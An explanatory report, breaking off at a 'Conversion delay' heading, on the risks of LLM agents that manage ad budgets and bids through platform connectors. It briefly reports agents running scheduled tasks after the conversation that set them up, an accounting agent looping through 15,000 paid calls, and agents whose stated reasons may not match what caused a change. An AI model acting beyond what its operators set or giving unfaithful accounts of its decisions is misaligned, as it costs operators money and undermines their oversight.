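# Risks of autonomous marketing agents whose reasoning operators cannot see

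## What marketing agents do and how they reach ad accounts

A marketing agent is a program that uses a large language model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to choose marketing actions and carry them out through software tools over several steps. It can move money between advertising campaigns, change how much an advertiser bids for a click, publish an ad or email a customer list, sometimes without a person approving each step. The operator is the advertiser, agency or employee who deploys the agent and is responsible for what it does.

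Advertisers have automated parts of this work for well over a decade, using fixed rules, scripts and the ad platforms' own bidding systems. Between October 2025 and November 2026, several large platforms also gave general-purpose AI assistants access to ad accounts, in some cases read-only and in others with the ability to make changes. An operator can now hand an agent a decision that costs money and be unable to explain afterwards why the agent made it. How much this matters depends on what the agent can view or change, and on how much of what it did anyone can reconstruct.

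### Auctions, bids and budgets

Platforms such as Google and Meta (the owner of Facebook and Instagram) sell much of their advertising space by auction. Each time a person runs a search or scrolls to an ad slot, the platform picks a winner based on the advertisers' bids and its own estimate of how the person will respond to each ad. In the simplest case, the bid is the most an advertiser will pay for one click. A campaign holds a goal and a set of ads, and its budget caps what it may spend over a day or a month. A conversion is an outcome the advertiser counts as success, such as a sale or a sign-up. Cost per acquisition (CPA) is spending divided by conversions.

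Suppose a shop that sells desk lamps gives a campaign $100 a day. Clicks cost $2, so the campaign gets 50 visitors, and 5 of them buy a lamp. The cost per acquisition (CPA) is $20. If a lamp earns the shop $30 before advertising costs, the campaign makes $50 a day. Then someone raises the bid until clicks cost $4. The same $100 buys 25 clicks and, if one visitor in ten still buys, 2.5 sales on an average day. The CPA doubles to $40 and the campaign loses $25 a day, but anyone watching only the budget would miss the loss because total spending is unchanged.

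### The agent's loop

An agent that manages this campaign works in a loop, in which it reads data, decides, acts, and leaves some record. Google describes the reading step in its guide to connecting AI assistants with Google Ads. A user asks how a campaign did this week, and the model picks a search tool from those available to it. The connecting software then queries the Google Ads API, the channel through which programs interact with the platform. The results go into the model's context (the text it works from), and the model writes an answer.

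An agent that can also act might compare two of the lamp shop's campaigns, find that one costs $40 per sale and the other $20, and call a tool to lower the budget of the $40 campaign. The platform records the edit in its change history. The next morning the agent reads the new figures and may change the budget again.

One instruction can set off many steps. In its documentation for advertisers, X (formerly Twitter) suggests first testing the agent by asking it, in a single sentence, for a paused campaign with a $10 daily budget and a $1 bid, targeting users in the United States. The model then looks up a payment method, creates the campaign, adds a line item (the part that holds the budget and the bid) and sets the targeting. It chooses these steps and their order itself.

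Recording is the least rigorous part of the loop. A columnist for Search Engine Journal, whose company Optmyzr sells its own connector, points out that a new keyword in an ad platform's interface stays in a table where it can be checked, while a chat's account of what happened scrolls away with the transcript. He also describes scheduled agent tasks that continue after the conversation in which somebody set them up.

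### Three layers of automation in one account

Several automated systems can work on the same account at once, and people often talk about them as if they were one thing.

The platform bidder is the ad platform's own system. The operator gives it a target, say a CPA of $20, and it sets the bid in each auction to try to meet that target. Its basic power is limited to setting bids, but it does so far more often than any person could review. The operator sees the target and the resulting totals, but isn't given a reason for each bid.

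Assistants inside a platform's own interface, such as Google's Ads Advisor and Amazon Ads' conversational Ads Agent, are a different kind of product. The Search Engine Journal columnist says Google's assistant can make minor changes on the user's behalf. He considers this type of assistant "safe by construction" because it can only press buttons that already exist and its changes appear in the change log as usual. That seems right about the kinds of changes it can make, but it is less reassuring about their size, because an existing budget field will also accept an unreasonable amount.

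The main concern here is the outside agent, an assistant such as Claude or ChatGPT, or a custom program, that runs apart from the platform and reaches the account through a connector. The connector's tools and the operator's permissions determine what it can change. It can also read information the platform doesn't have. The columnist mentions profit margins, behaviour on the advertiser's website, and an email in which a client asked the agency to stop bidding on a product line. The operator can see the conversation, if there was one, and the edits in the change history. That history would show that the agent cut a budget, but not that it did so because of a spreadsheet stored elsewhere.

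An outside agent often works on top of the platform's bidder, changing a budget or a target and leaving the bidder to set individual bids. Outside agents cannot access Meta's bidding algorithm or auction internals, according to MCP Directory's *Meta Ads MCP and CLI*, a guide on a site that lists connectors and not a strong source. Media buyers expected such limits when Meta opened its accounts, and one told the trade publication Digiday that letting outside tools make decisions across campaigns was what Meta was "least likely to open up". So when results fall after an agent's edit, the operator has to investigate both the agent and the platform bidder, and the bidder provides no explanation of its decisions.

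### What the official connectors allow

Most of the new connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for presenting a connector's data and actions to an AI assistant as a list of tools. The software that presents them is called an MCP server. *MCP Connectors for Ad Platforms* (Bhavin M., 2026), a marketing blog's overview, reports that by November 2026 Google, Meta, Amazon, TikTok, Microsoft, Snapchat and X all had official servers and Pinterest had announced one. The servers differ in the write access they allow, which is permission to change an account rather than only read it.

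Meta gave outside agents wide write access from the start. It launched its AI connectors on 29 April 2026, according to the trade site PPC Land, amid unconfirmed claims that advertisers had lost accounts after linking AI tools on their own. In July, Levitan and Patel (2026) announced on the company's blog, in *Meta's ads MCP server is now available for developers*, that any developer with a Meta app could use the underlying server. Meta's *Ad creation and management* lists tools that create campaigns, ad sets and ads, and leave each new item paused. A separate tool activates the item, which starts spending, and another tool edits existing items.

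Meta adds that "your AI client asks for confirmation before activation". The client is the assistant program on the operator's side, so this safeguard depends on software that usually isn't Meta's. The paused start protects only new items. Meta lists no paused stage for edits to running campaigns, where most of an established advertiser's money would be.

Meta offers a firmer control, which Levitan and Patel describe as rules that an operator attaches to an ad account to limit what an agent may do there. For instance, the rules can let an agent read performance data but not change budgets, campaigns or creative (the images and text of the ads). A developer can apply the same rules to many accounts at once. Levitan and Patel suggest starting with read-only or approval-required settings and allowing more as confidence grows.

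X launched its advertising server in August 2026. Rijo (2026), in *X Ads MCP gives Grok and Claude Code 23 tools*, counted ten tools out of 23 that could alter a live account; X's documentation has since grown to 74 tools. Reading and writing are separate permissions, so an operator can let an agent read the account without letting it make changes. New campaigns and line items always start paused, but an agent with write access could create a campaign and immediately activate it, unless its instructions or the assistant program stop it. The tools that activate campaigns and line items are among the ten Rijo lists, and X describes no separate permission for using them. Rijo's view that the paused default keeps a deliberate human step before spending therefore seems too generous.

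Google has moved more slowly. Its server came out in October 2025 and could only read data. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google Ads MCP server gains 4 write tools, still can't change budgets* that Google released a version with four write tools on 2 November 2026. These tools create assets such as images, text and links to the advertiser's site, upload videos to YouTube, and manage the labels advertisers use to sort their campaigns. Each change requires a dry run and then a confirmation with a checksum. The server still cannot create or change campaigns, budgets, bids or keywords.

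These powers are modest, but a standard installation enables them, and Google's guide, last updated three days before the release, still described the mode as read-only. An agency that approved the tool based on that description may now be running it with powers that were never approved.

The read-only limit applies to one connector, and an agent can still change the account behind it by other routes. Google's guide recommends a companion tool that writes code for the Google Ads API, including scripts that make changes. Other companies sell write access. Windsor.ai, a data-connector firm, announced in a June press release, *Windsor.ai Expands Cross-Channel Ad Campaign Execution Capabilities to Claude, ChatGPT, and Copilot* (2026), that its connector could pause Google Ads campaigns, adjust their budgets and set bid strategies from a chat.

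Sources disagree about whether Amazon's server can change ad accounts or only read them. Rijo, writing about X, says Amazon's server was read-only at launch. Amazon describes the server, which is in open beta, as a layer that turns plain-language prompts into calls to its advertising API. Mobile Marketing Reads' *Amazon Ads launches open beta of MCP Server* lists tools that create product campaigns from start to finish and extend them into new countries, and Marketing Dive gives much the same description. Creating a campaign requires write access, so the read-only label is hard to accept for the open beta.

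Access also varies among the smaller platforms. Snap currently gives read-only access to Snapchat accounts and plans to add write access. Digiday's *Marketers embrace AI for social and retail media* reports that TikTok designed its server for creating and managing campaigns.

On Meta and X, the agent signs in with a person's own login and has the same access as that person. For a small shop, that means one ad account, but for an employee of a large agency it may mean every client's account.

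### Email, posts and customer lists

Marketing automation tools hold a company's contact lists, message templates and rules about who receives what (a reminder to someone who abandoned a shopping basket, for example). An agent with write access to such a tool can choose the recipients, write the message and send it. The Search Engine Journal columnist gives the small example of a scheduled task that uses one connector to look for search terms that are losing money and another to send a follow-up email.

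X opened a separate server for ordinary social media posts on 30 June 2026, according to MCP Playground, a site about connectors, and that server does not reach ad campaigns. Meta's advertising tools, by contrast, include one that turns an existing Instagram post into a paid ad and another that adds people to an advertising audience, or removes them, by uploading scrambled personal data from a customer list. An agent that works across these systems can therefore carry a mistake about who belongs on a list from the mailing tool into the ad account.

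Sending email also differs from advertising in when a person can step in. A new ad campaign can stay paused until somebody reviews it, but an email goes to the recipient's inbox once it is sent, so the review has to happen before sending.

### Agents that buy from other agents

Publishers can sell ad space directly instead of through a platform's auction, and the Ad Context Protocol (AdCP) is an attempt to let software handle both sides of those deals. Digiday's *WTF is Ad Context Protocol (AdCP)?* describes it as an open-source common language, built on MCP and similar standards, in which a buyer's agent and a seller's agent exchange structured information about audiences, available space and campaign goals. An advertiser might ask for environmentally minded car buyers on internet-connected television in the United States this week. Its agent sends this request to publishers' agents, they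 agree on terms, and the campaign runs on the publisher's own ad server or in a private marketplace. The older OpenRTB standard handles auctions for single ad views in real time, whereas an AdCP reply may take seconds or days, which leaves room for a person to approve it. The founding members are Optable, PubMatic, Scope3, Swivel, Triton Digital and Yahoo, which all have a commercial interest in this market. They promise better audit records than today's automated buying has.

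### How far operators delegate

Although agents can reach ad accounts, marketers were mostly holding back from using them going into 2026. Digiday's *Marketing workflows benefit from AI*, based on a survey of 142 brand and agency professionals from the last quarter of 2025, names trust and complexity as the obstacles to wider adoption. When Digiday surveyed more than 100 marketers in the first quarter of 2026, it concluded that most did not yet trust agents with ad budgets.

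By May some companies were trying it, though the public examples give little detail. In Digiday's *The AI paradox*, the marketing chief of Ally Bank says her team has begun testing automated tools in its media buying, without giving specifics. The clothing retailer Duluth had been willing to let agents handle bidding and manage ad variations, while people kept a closer watch on the brand's voice. The snack brand LUNA Bar let agents help only with brainstorming. The article attributes part of this caution to how little marketers can see of how agents make decisions.

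The most detailed figures come from MediaPost's *Advertisers Love AI Until It Reaches For The Budget* (August 2026), which reported that marketers were glad to have AI analyse performance and draft ads, but much less comfortable letting it control budgets or adjust bids unsupervised. The article probably reports a survey on the same question that StackAdapt, a Toronto company that sells advertising software, published a day earlier.

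Rijo (2026), in *Only 6% of marketers act on in-platform AI recommendations, StackAdapt finds*, gives the sample as 500 marketing and advertising professionals, whom the research firm NewtonX questioned between 19 May and 8 June 2026, plus 187 of StackAdapt's own clients. Agreement fell as the AI's authority rose:

| What the AI does | Respondents who agreed |
|---|---|
| Recommends actions while people decide | 90% |
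| Prepares actions for a person to approve | 89% |
| Acts within rules that people set | 78% |
| Operates autonomously once it has proven its performance | 50% |

Rijo infers from the last row that respondents care more about who answers for the outcome than about accuracy, since the question already assumed good performance. That may be so, but they may also have doubted whether anyone could prove good performance, or whether last quarter's proof would hold next quarter. It is arguably more striking that 78% of these marketers would let software act without case-by-case approval, provided somebody had set the rules. An agent with write access and a spending cap fits that description fairly well.

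The figures for behaviour are lower than those for stated comfort, though. Only 6% in the same survey said they almost always act on the recommendations that AI makes inside ad platforms. In September IAB Europe, a trade association, published a survey of actual use. Digiday's *AI is changing programmatic buying faster than who controls it* reports that of the 47 respondents who answered the survey's question on autonomy, 36 either had no agentic system in everyday use or had one at the two lowest levels, where people direct the agent or plan alongside it. The other 11 had more independent systems. The sample is too small to support a percentage for the industry.

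Two autumn surveys suggest more delegation, but neither is about agents changing accounts. *Marketers still spend 10 hours a week on manual optimization, DV finds* (Rijo, 2026) covers a survey by the measurement company DoubleVerify, in which 50% of 2,020 marketers in 25 countries used third-party AI bidding, up from 42%. Much of that may be conventional bidding software, and manual work fell by only 14 minutes a week. *Senior marketers are more confident than ever* (Campaign Brief, 2026) covers a report by the agency Bench Media, in which 38% of senior marketers sign off AI strategy without human review. A strategy document does not spend money by itself, but the figure suggests that marketers are less uniformly cautious than the other surveys indicate.

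### What "visibility" can mean

An operator who complains that they can't see what an agent does may mean any of four things. Suppose the lamp shop's agent cuts one campaign's budget from $100 to $60 on a Tuesday morning.

An operator who wants to see what changed and when can normally check the platform's change history. Meta's *Ads MCP Server* lists tools that let an agent read the account's activity log, the same history that people see in Ads Manager.

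An operator may want to know which figures the agent pulled, for which dates, and what instructions it had at the time. If the agent read Monday's sales before all of them had come in, the change history looks the same as it would after a sound decision.

The agent may also state its reasons, for example that it cut the budget because the cost per sale had doubled to $40. Marketers in the StackAdapt survey asked for this kind of visibility. A third said a clear explanation or rationale would make them act on a recommendation. Explanation was also the lowest rated of the five aspects of platform advice they scored, with 31% positive.

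The actual cause of the cut might be the doubled cost, as the agent wrote. It might equally be a column the agent misread or a leftover instruction to favour another product. Researchers call a stated reason faithful if it matches the actual cause, and neither a change history nor a well-written explanation can establish that it does. A language model can write a clear rationale for almost any change on request, so the stated reason, which is the most likely of the four to persuade these marketers to act, is also the easiest to supply.

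## How agents overspend or misallocate a budget

Suppose the lamp shop's agent decides to raise a campaign's daily budget from $50 to $60. It calls the connector's budget tool with the campaign's identifier and a number, which the connector passes to the platform. The platform replaces the old budget, and its software then sets how much to spend each hour. The agent plays no part until it next reads the account. The operator can lose money because the agent chose a bad amount, because the platform's software read the number in a different unit from the one the agent intended, or because the platform may spend more in a day than the daily budget.

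### What a daily budget permits

On the large platforms, a daily budget is an average. For most campaigns, according to Google's *About spending limits*, Google may charge up to twice the daily budget on any one day and up to 30.4 times the daily budget in a month (365 days divided by 12). Google absorbs any cost above either limit. Google's *About overdelivery and your average daily budget* states that advertisers can't opt out of the daily variation or use the daily budget to set a strict cap. OpenAI's *Daily budgets* describes much the same rules for ads in ChatGPT, but with a weekly limit instead of a monthly one.

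Sources differ on how far Meta can exceed a daily budget. Meta's *Budgets*, a page for developers last updated in November 2025, puts the limit at 25% above the daily budget on a good day. Jon Loomer's blog post *Increased Budget Flexibility* quotes a message in Meta's Ads Manager that puts it at 75%, with a weekly limit of seven times the daily budget. Loomer writes that Meta is rolling out this change, so the limit may differ between accounts.

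| Platform | Most it may charge in one day on a $100 daily budget | Longer limit |
|---|---|---|
| Google Ads, most campaigns | $200 | $3,040 a month |
| Meta | $125 or $175, depending on the source | $700 a week |
| ChatGPT Ads | $200 | $700 a week |

Some settings loosen these limits. Google campaigns that charge per conversion have only the monthly limit. Google also offers a total budget for campaigns of 3 to 90 days, which firmly caps spending over the whole period but removes the daily cap. A Google campaign that runs only on certain days can spend up to twice its daily budget for each active day, so a $100 daily budget with eight active days in the month allows $1,600, rather than the $800 an operator might expect. Meta lets advertisers schedule temporary increases for busy periods that raise the budget to as much as eight times its daily level.

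The rules on budget edits matter more when an agent makes the edits, because it can change a budget many times a day. Google's *How budget changes take effect* gives the example of a $10 budget that is raised to $50 and then lowered to $5 on the same day. Google's spending limit for that day is $100, twice the highest of the three budgets. So if an agent raises a budget by mistake, the higher limit lasts for the rest of the day, even if the agent corrects the budget ten minutes later. Google does start working towards the lower budget after the correction, so actual spending may stay far below the limit.

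An edit also restarts the monthly calculation. After a change, the campaign may spend the new budget multiplied by the days left in the month, regardless of what it spent before. In Google's own example, a campaign has a $10 daily budget for the first 15 days of September and a $20 daily budget for the last 15. It could spend $300 in the first half, which is the whole month's allowance at the old budget, and another $300 in the second, for a total of $600 instead of the $450 that the daily budgets add up to. Under the published rules, an agent that adjusts budgets every few days keeps restarting the calculation, which weakens the averaging that should offset an expensive day. How often real campaigns spend this way depends on demand for the ads.

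### Wrong units, repeated calls and misplaced budgets

Advertising APIs often express money in very small units. Google's uses micros, defined in *BudgetOption* as millionths of the account's currency unit. Meta's uses cents for US dollars, so a daily budget of 2000 means $20. But the conversion depends on the currency. Meta's *Currency Codes* lists a multiplier of 100 for dollars and euros, and 1 for the yen, the Korean won and nine others, including the Hungarian forint and the Taiwan dollar. Those last two officially have subunits, so general knowledge about currencies won't always give the right multiplier.

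Suppose one agent manages an American and a Japanese account on Meta. To set a $20 budget in the American account, it multiplies by 100 and correctly sends 2000. To set a ¥3,000 budget in the Japanese account, it multiplies by 100 again and sends 300000, which Meta treats as ¥300,000 a day. With the 25% allowance, the campaign may spend ¥375,000 on its first day, 125 times the intended budget. With the 75% allowance, it may spend ¥525,000. The weekly limit becomes ¥2.1 million instead of ¥21,000. The daily and weekly limits don't catch the error because Meta calculates both from the wrong number.

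Forgetting to convert a budget to micros causes underspending. In the developer forum thread *How to convert the campaign budget from micros google ads API* (2021), a developer who wanted a budget of 2,000 rupees had sent Google the number 2000 and got a budget of 0.002. Google's support team replied that the right number was 2,000,000,000. A campaign with such a small budget hardly runs, so its owner loses sales. Overspending tends to come from converting an amount that needs no conversion, or from converting twice.

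Connectors make budgets easier to get wrong because they use different units. Glama, a site that lists connectors, describes one for Meta that expects cents. AdCrunch's *meta_update_budget*, the manual page for another connector's budget tool, specifies whole currency units. Another version of that page, apparently from a preview build, specifies cents, so that 1000 means €10. If an agent kept using cents after a switch to whole units, it would enter 1000 for a €10 budget and set one of €1,000. AdCrunch checks the amount before it reaches Meta, but a person has to confirm only increases, so a mistaken decrease that nearly stops a campaign could still get through.

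An agent can also overspend by repeating a request that already succeeded. If the reply gets lost, the agent may see only an error message and try again. Repeating a request to set a budget to $60 does no harm, but repeating a request to create a campaign with a $60 budget leaves the account with two campaigns and twice the potential spending. A percentage increase can also be applied twice. An agent told to add 20% to a $50 budget sets it to $60, sees an error, reads the current budget, adds 20% to that and sets it to $72. AdCrunch gives agents a tool for checking whether Meta applied a change, which prevents these errors if the agent uses it before trying again. Meta and X also start new campaigns paused, so a duplicate costs nothing until someone activates it.

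An agent can also set the right budget at the wrong level of an ad account. A Google campaign contains ad groups (sets of related ads and keywords) that share its budget. The Search Engine Journal columnist warns that an agent could confuse campaigns with ad groups and build dozens of campaigns when the operator had asked for a few ad groups. With a daily budget of $50 per campaign, 24 campaigns can spend $1,200 a day, while 24 ad groups in one campaign can spend about $50. On Meta, the budget can be set for the campaign or for the ad sets within it, so an agent that gives $50 to each of five ad sets instead of the campaign has committed $250.

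The columnist describes a type of failure but doesn't report a loss from it. He reports a milder problem from experience. His company's agent once tried to build whole new automation strategies just to fetch some data, which wasted time and added computing costs but broke nothing.

### Permitted steps that add up

An agent can overspend without making any technical error. Suppose the operator forbids any single change that raises a budget by more than 20%. An agent that makes the maximum change ten times takes a $50 daily budget to $60, then $72, and finally to about $310 (50 × 1.2¹⁰). Under Google's monthly rule, the most the campaign could cost in a full month rises from $1,520 to about $9,400. Each change obeys the 20% rule because that rule limits only the increase over the previous budget. A limit on the total change since the start of the month would have stopped the agent at the second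 or third raise, depending on where the operator set it.

An agent likely keeps raising a campaign's budget because the campaign's average results still look good. Say the lamp shop spends $100 a day on campaign A, which brings 5 sales at $20 each, and $100 on campaign B, which brings 2.5 sales at $40 each. The agent moves all of B's money to A. Campaign A has already reached the people most likely to buy a lamp, so its second $100 brings only 2 more sales. A's average cost is now about $29 per sale, still well below B's $40. But the extra sales cost $50 each, and the shop's total has fallen from 7.5 sales a day to 7.

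The mathematics of budget allocation explains the mistake. Song, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *DARA*, consider an advertiser who divides a fixed budget B among several time periods. If v(b) is the value that an amount b brings in a given period, and each extra dollar brings a little less than the one before, then the best division satisfies

v₁′(b₁) = v₂′(b₂) = … = v_T′(b_T), with b₁ + b₂ + … + b_T = B,

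where v′ is the value of the next dollar and T is the number of periods. If the next dollar were worth more in one period than in another, the advertiser could gain by moving a dollar across. The same reasoning applies to campaigns. An agent that compares average costs is looking at the wrong quantity, and the reports it reads usually show averages.

Song and colleagues also argue that language models lack the numerical precision this task requires. They found that a single model with a few examples in its prompt struggled to pick up the pattern in past results and to make fine adjustments. Their system splits the work between two models and trains both further, and they report that it beat the alternatives on advertising data and in simulations. An ordinary marketing agent has had no such training, so it may well be right about whether to raise or lower a budget but poor at judging by how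 much.

### Spending ahead of the evidence

Even a sensible reallocation is a guess until the results come in. Popov, a media executive, calls the money committed in the meantime the "proof gap" in the opinion piece *Who Eats The Spending Gap When Agentic Spend Outpaces Proof Of Impact?* In his hypothetical example, an agent managing $200,000 starts moving $1,000 an hour to an untried combination of internet-connected television and ads on retailers' sites. The first sales figures good enough to judge the change take 48 hours to arrive. By then the agent has committed $48,000, almost a quarter of the budget, and the figures give only an estimate with a margin of error.

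The amount an agent spends before results arrive is its rate of spending multiplied by the wait. A campaign budget limits total spending and a pacing setting limits the rate, but neither limits how much spending can depend on one untested change. Faster measurement can shorten the wait only so far, because customers take time to buy. An agent can also change bids, audiences and channels together, and then several budgets depend on the same guess.

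Popov's remedy is a risk budget, the most an agent may commit to an unproven change before it must show evidence or get fresh approval. In his example, the limit is $12,000. The parties agree in advance on what counts as evidence, which can't include the agent's own confidence. The waiting period has to suit the product, because a car or a mortgage takes far longer to sell than a snack. If the evidence is late, the agent pauses the expansion. The agent doesn't control the limit, so it can't restart the count by moving the money to another channel or handing the work to a second agent.

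This seems better than a percentage rule because it limits what the operator is worried about, but it also limits how much the agent can learn. At $1,000 an hour, the agent would use up $12,000 in 12 hours and then have to wait at least another 36. Spreading the money over the full 48 hours would mean spending only $250 an hour. At $40 per sale, $12,000 buys about 300 sales, while $48,000, the total for 48 hours at $1,000 an hour, buys 1,200. Chance alone typically moves a count of 300 by about 6% and a count of 1,200 by about 3%. A large brand may find that difference acceptable. At the lamp shop, a $200 test buys ten sales at $20 each, and chance moves that number by about three, so the shop could easily approve a bad change or reject a good one.

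The test Popov wants is also harder than counting sales. It estimates how many outcomes the ads changed by comparing people who saw them with similar people who didn't. Meta's connector can set up such tests, according to Levitan and Patel, who list conversion lift studies among its uses. But an agent that designs and interprets the test of its own decision hardly provides independent evidence, even if the platform runs the test correctly.

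Someone also has to decide what counts as one change. If an agent raises a budget on Monday, rewrites the ads on Tuesday and adds a new audience on Wednesday, it could treat these as three tests with $12,000 each or as one test with $12,000 in total. Popov rules out the most obvious ways around the limit, but unclear cases are common in ordinary campaign management, and software enforcing the limit would need rules to cover them all.

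### Who bears the loss

A risk budget reduces the size of a loss, but the advertiser usually still pays for it. The advertiser can stop further spending, but the publisher expects payment for the ads it has already delivered. Google's promise to absorb overspending doesn't help, because it covers only amounts above limits that Google calculates from the operator's own budget. If the agent adds an extra zero to that budget, the limits rise too.

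Popov therefore proposes a separate guarantee, in which a seller or insurer agrees to pay a set amount if results fall short in a specified way. Advertising already has a modest version called a make-good, in which a seller who delivers too few ad views supplies more. He also mentions the reinsurer Munich Re, which has backed AI vendors' performance guarantees since 2018, and TikTok. On some automated shopping campaigns, TikTok gives ad credits when the return falls below 90% of the daily target. TikTok measures the results itself. It also excludes any day when a campaign is paused, so an operator who followed Popov's advice and paused a doubtful campaign could lose that day's protection.

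Popov acknowledges that a guarantee's terms matter more than the promise itself. A vendor that earns a share of spending loses income whenever its agent pauses, so it has an incentive to keep the agent spending unless the guarantee's payout is large enough to outweigh that income. He predicts that by the end of 2027 at least one advertising deal between independent firms will settle from escrow (money that a third party holds until both sides meet the terms), with cash compensation for counting errors. This cautious prediction suggests that most operators should expect to bear the loss themselves for now.

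### Agents in a simulated marketplace

The best evidence about how language models handle money over many decisions comes from simulation. In *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026), a study by a team at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, models ran a wholesale shop that bought from suppliers and sold to businesses abroad. Each model started with $80,000 and had 30 simulated days to choose products, set prices, answer customers, obtain permits and set advertising budgets, using more than 60 tools. The products and supplier offers came from real Alibaba listings, and 60 scripted sellers competed with the model. The team ran each of 15 models ten times in the same simulated world.

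Average final net worth ranged from $20,856 for MiniMax M2.5 to $188,488 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models lost money in 51% of runs, and only four models finished every run with at least their starting capital. Gemini 3.1 Pro wasn't one of the four. It fell below $80,000 in one run out of ten, and an operator with a single business might care about that more than the average. A strategy written by human experts, using only information available to the models, made $436,195.

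Pan and colleagues also compared how two models dealt with unprofitable advertising. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol began with three small tests, all of which lost money at first. It stopped two and cut the third to $2 a day. The third went on to make $151.82 after advertising costs. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, also identified that ads on one of its trade routes were losing money, but it kept stopping and restarting them. Its return on advertising for the whole run was −1.87, so the orders from its ads must have lost money even before counting the cost of the ads.

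An agent that correctly diagnoses a loss and then keeps paying for it is worrying to trust with a budget, but the comparison uses only one run of each model. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 usually made money from its ads. Its advertising return averaged 4.2, higher than that of several models with better overall results, though below GPT-5.6 Sol's 9.0. It still finished with $55,742 on average, and its thin margins and $18,400 in fines for trading without permits probably hurt it more than advertising did.

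The team also tested scripted advertising policies. A policy of small tests added $21.45 of net worth per advertising dollar, while one that spent without checking results added $4.94. Pan and colleagues take this as support for careful testing. However, the careless policy spent almost six times as much and added more net worth overall, nearly $30 for every $21 the careful policy added. The simulated market seems to reward advertising generously, so an operator shouldn't expect unchecked spending to do as well on a real platform.

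In another experiment, the team repeatedly copied a simulated business run by the model Qwen 3.8 Max Preview, let the copies continue separately and kept the two most promising ones. The final result was $108,878 when the team chose every five days and $93,111 when it chose every day, which was about the same as the best of six ordinary runs. The copy that looked strongest after one day often didn't do best by the end, because stock took time to arrive and sell. This case study used only one model, but it illustrates why an agent that reviews its campaigns every morning may do worse than one that waits.

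Business Arena can't show how often agents make expensive mistakes in real ad accounts. The models set advertising budgets through structured tools and didn't have to deal with a live platform's bidding system or its rules on daily overspending. Depending on the model, up to 1.23% of calls failed, but failed calls are usually harmless, and the failure rate leaves out valid calls with the wrong amount, which would count as successes. The simulator also kept a complete record linking each sale to the decisions behind it, which no real advertiser has. Every run used the same simulated world, so the ranking of the models could change in another one.

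### Losses on real accounts

There appears to be no well-documented public case of an agent built on a language model losing a large sum on a real ad account. This is only limited reassurance, because official write access is just months old on most platforms, most marketers still keep agents away from their budgets, and a company that lost money this way would have little reason to publicise it. A change history may also show a bad edit without showing that an agent chose it.

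In 2024, two years before Meta opened its accounts to outside agents, advertisers reported that Meta's automated campaigns were overspending. Those campaigns ran on Meta's own delivery system, so the reports are evidence of overspending by platform automation, not by language models.

The closest documented case comes from accounting. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026), a software company's blog post, summarises an incident from a report by Google Cloud and its security firm Mandiant. A financial company had assigned an agent to fix irregularities in its ledger. The agent came across a corrupted empty value, the tool it used to format the record failed, and it kept trying to correct the problem. In less than an hour it made over 15,000 paid API calls, cost the company about $50,000 and disrupted live transactions, although nobody had attacked it.

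The company lost that money on computing charges, so the figure doesn't indicate the likely size of an advertising loss. But an agent managing ads could get stuck in the same way. If it were editing one ad budget, the platform's daily limit would still apply. If it were creating campaigns, each successful call would add another budget, and the total would have no such limit unless the new campaigns started paused or the account had its own cap.

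## How agents set bids on late or misleading results

A budget caps what a campaign can spend, but the bid largely determines what that money buys. As a basic rule, the bid for a click should be about the target CPA multiplied by the chance that the click leads to a conversion:

bid per click ≈ target CPA × predicted chance of conversion

If the lamp shop will pay $20 for a sale and a visitor has a 5% chance of buying, the bid is $20 × 0.05 = $1. For a visitor with a 10% chance, the bid is $2. If the prediction is too high, the shop overpays. For example, if the shop pays $1 per click but only 4% of those visitors buy, a sale takes 25 clicks on average and the CPA is $25.

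Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *LBM*, give a more general formula for an advertiser with a fixed budget and one or more cost limits:

b\* = λ₀v + λ₁p₁C₁ + λ₂p₂C₂ + …

Here v is the value of showing the ad, each C is a cost limit such as the target CPA, and each p is the outcome the limit applies to, such as the predicted chance of conversion. The λs are weights that the bidding system adjusts during the campaign, often about every half hour. If there is only one limit, with λ₀ = 0 and λ₁ = 1, the formula reduces to the basic rule.

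An outside agent usually changes only the target and leaves the prediction to the platform's bidder, such as Google's Smart Bidding. According to Google's *Setting Smarter Search Bids*, when a campaign has few conversions of its own, Smart Bidding starts with predictions based on wider data about searches and refines them as results come in. If the agent lowers the target from $20 to $15, the bid for a visitor with a 5% predicted chance of converting drops from $1 to 75 cents, although the agent doesn't set that bid itself.

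Some agents change bids directly. TechRadar's *Where should AI agents stop and human judgement begin?*, an opinion piece by the marketing head of the ad network PropellerAds, gives the example of telling an agent to raise bids by 15% on the three best performers. It also warns that an agent working from last night's data will miss a competitor's announcement this morning.

### Two controllers reacting to the same results

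Suppose the chance that a click leads to a sale drops from 5% to 3.3%. At $1 a click, the lamp shop's CPA rises to $30. The platform bidder lowers its prediction and bids 67 cents, which brings the CPA back to $20. The next morning the agent reads yesterday's $30 and cuts the target CPA by a third, to $13.33, so the bid falls again, to 44 cents. Either correction alone would have been enough, but together they cut the bid by 56% when 33% was needed, and the shop loses auctions it could have won at a profit.

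Averaging over a longer period doesn't necessarily help. If the agent looks at the past seven days, the expensive days stay in its figures for a week, and it may cut the target again each morning. When those days drop out, the CPA looks much better and the agent may raise the target too far. No published source appears to measure how often outside agents and platform bidders overcorrect like this, but nothing in the setup prevents it.

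Platform bidders also need time to settle after a change, and Google's guidance is inconsistent about how freely advertisers can make changes. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Conversion Measurement Doc Updated With Timing & Data Sources* (2026) quotes a July addition to Google's documentation that gives a learning phase of 7 to 14 days and warns that frequent manual changes to budgets, targets or conversion goals will reset it. But Google's *Finding success with Smart Bidding* encourages advertisers to change targets as their business requires and says the bidder "can perform well with rapid target changes". Perhaps the bidder copes with rapid changes but takes longer to reach its best results. An operator whose agent runs every day would be safer assuming the stricter warning applies, since daily edits could keep a campaign in the learning phase indefinitely.

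The two pages agree more on when to judge a change. *Finding success with Smart Bidding* recommends waiting one or two full conversion cycles (the usual time from click to conversion), and in a separate guide Google excludes the learning period from the evaluation. An agent that checks the CPA three days after an edit is partly measuring the disruption the edit caused.

Sobrado (2026) reports in *What I Learned Spending Thousands on Meta Ads* that a Meta ad set needs about 50 of the chosen outcomes a week to leave the learning phase. At $20 a sale, that takes $1,000 a week, but the lamp shop spends $700 a week on a campaign. If an agent divides that campaign into five ad sets to test more ideas, each gets about seven sales a week, and Meta's system has even less data to learn from in each one.

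### Conversion delay

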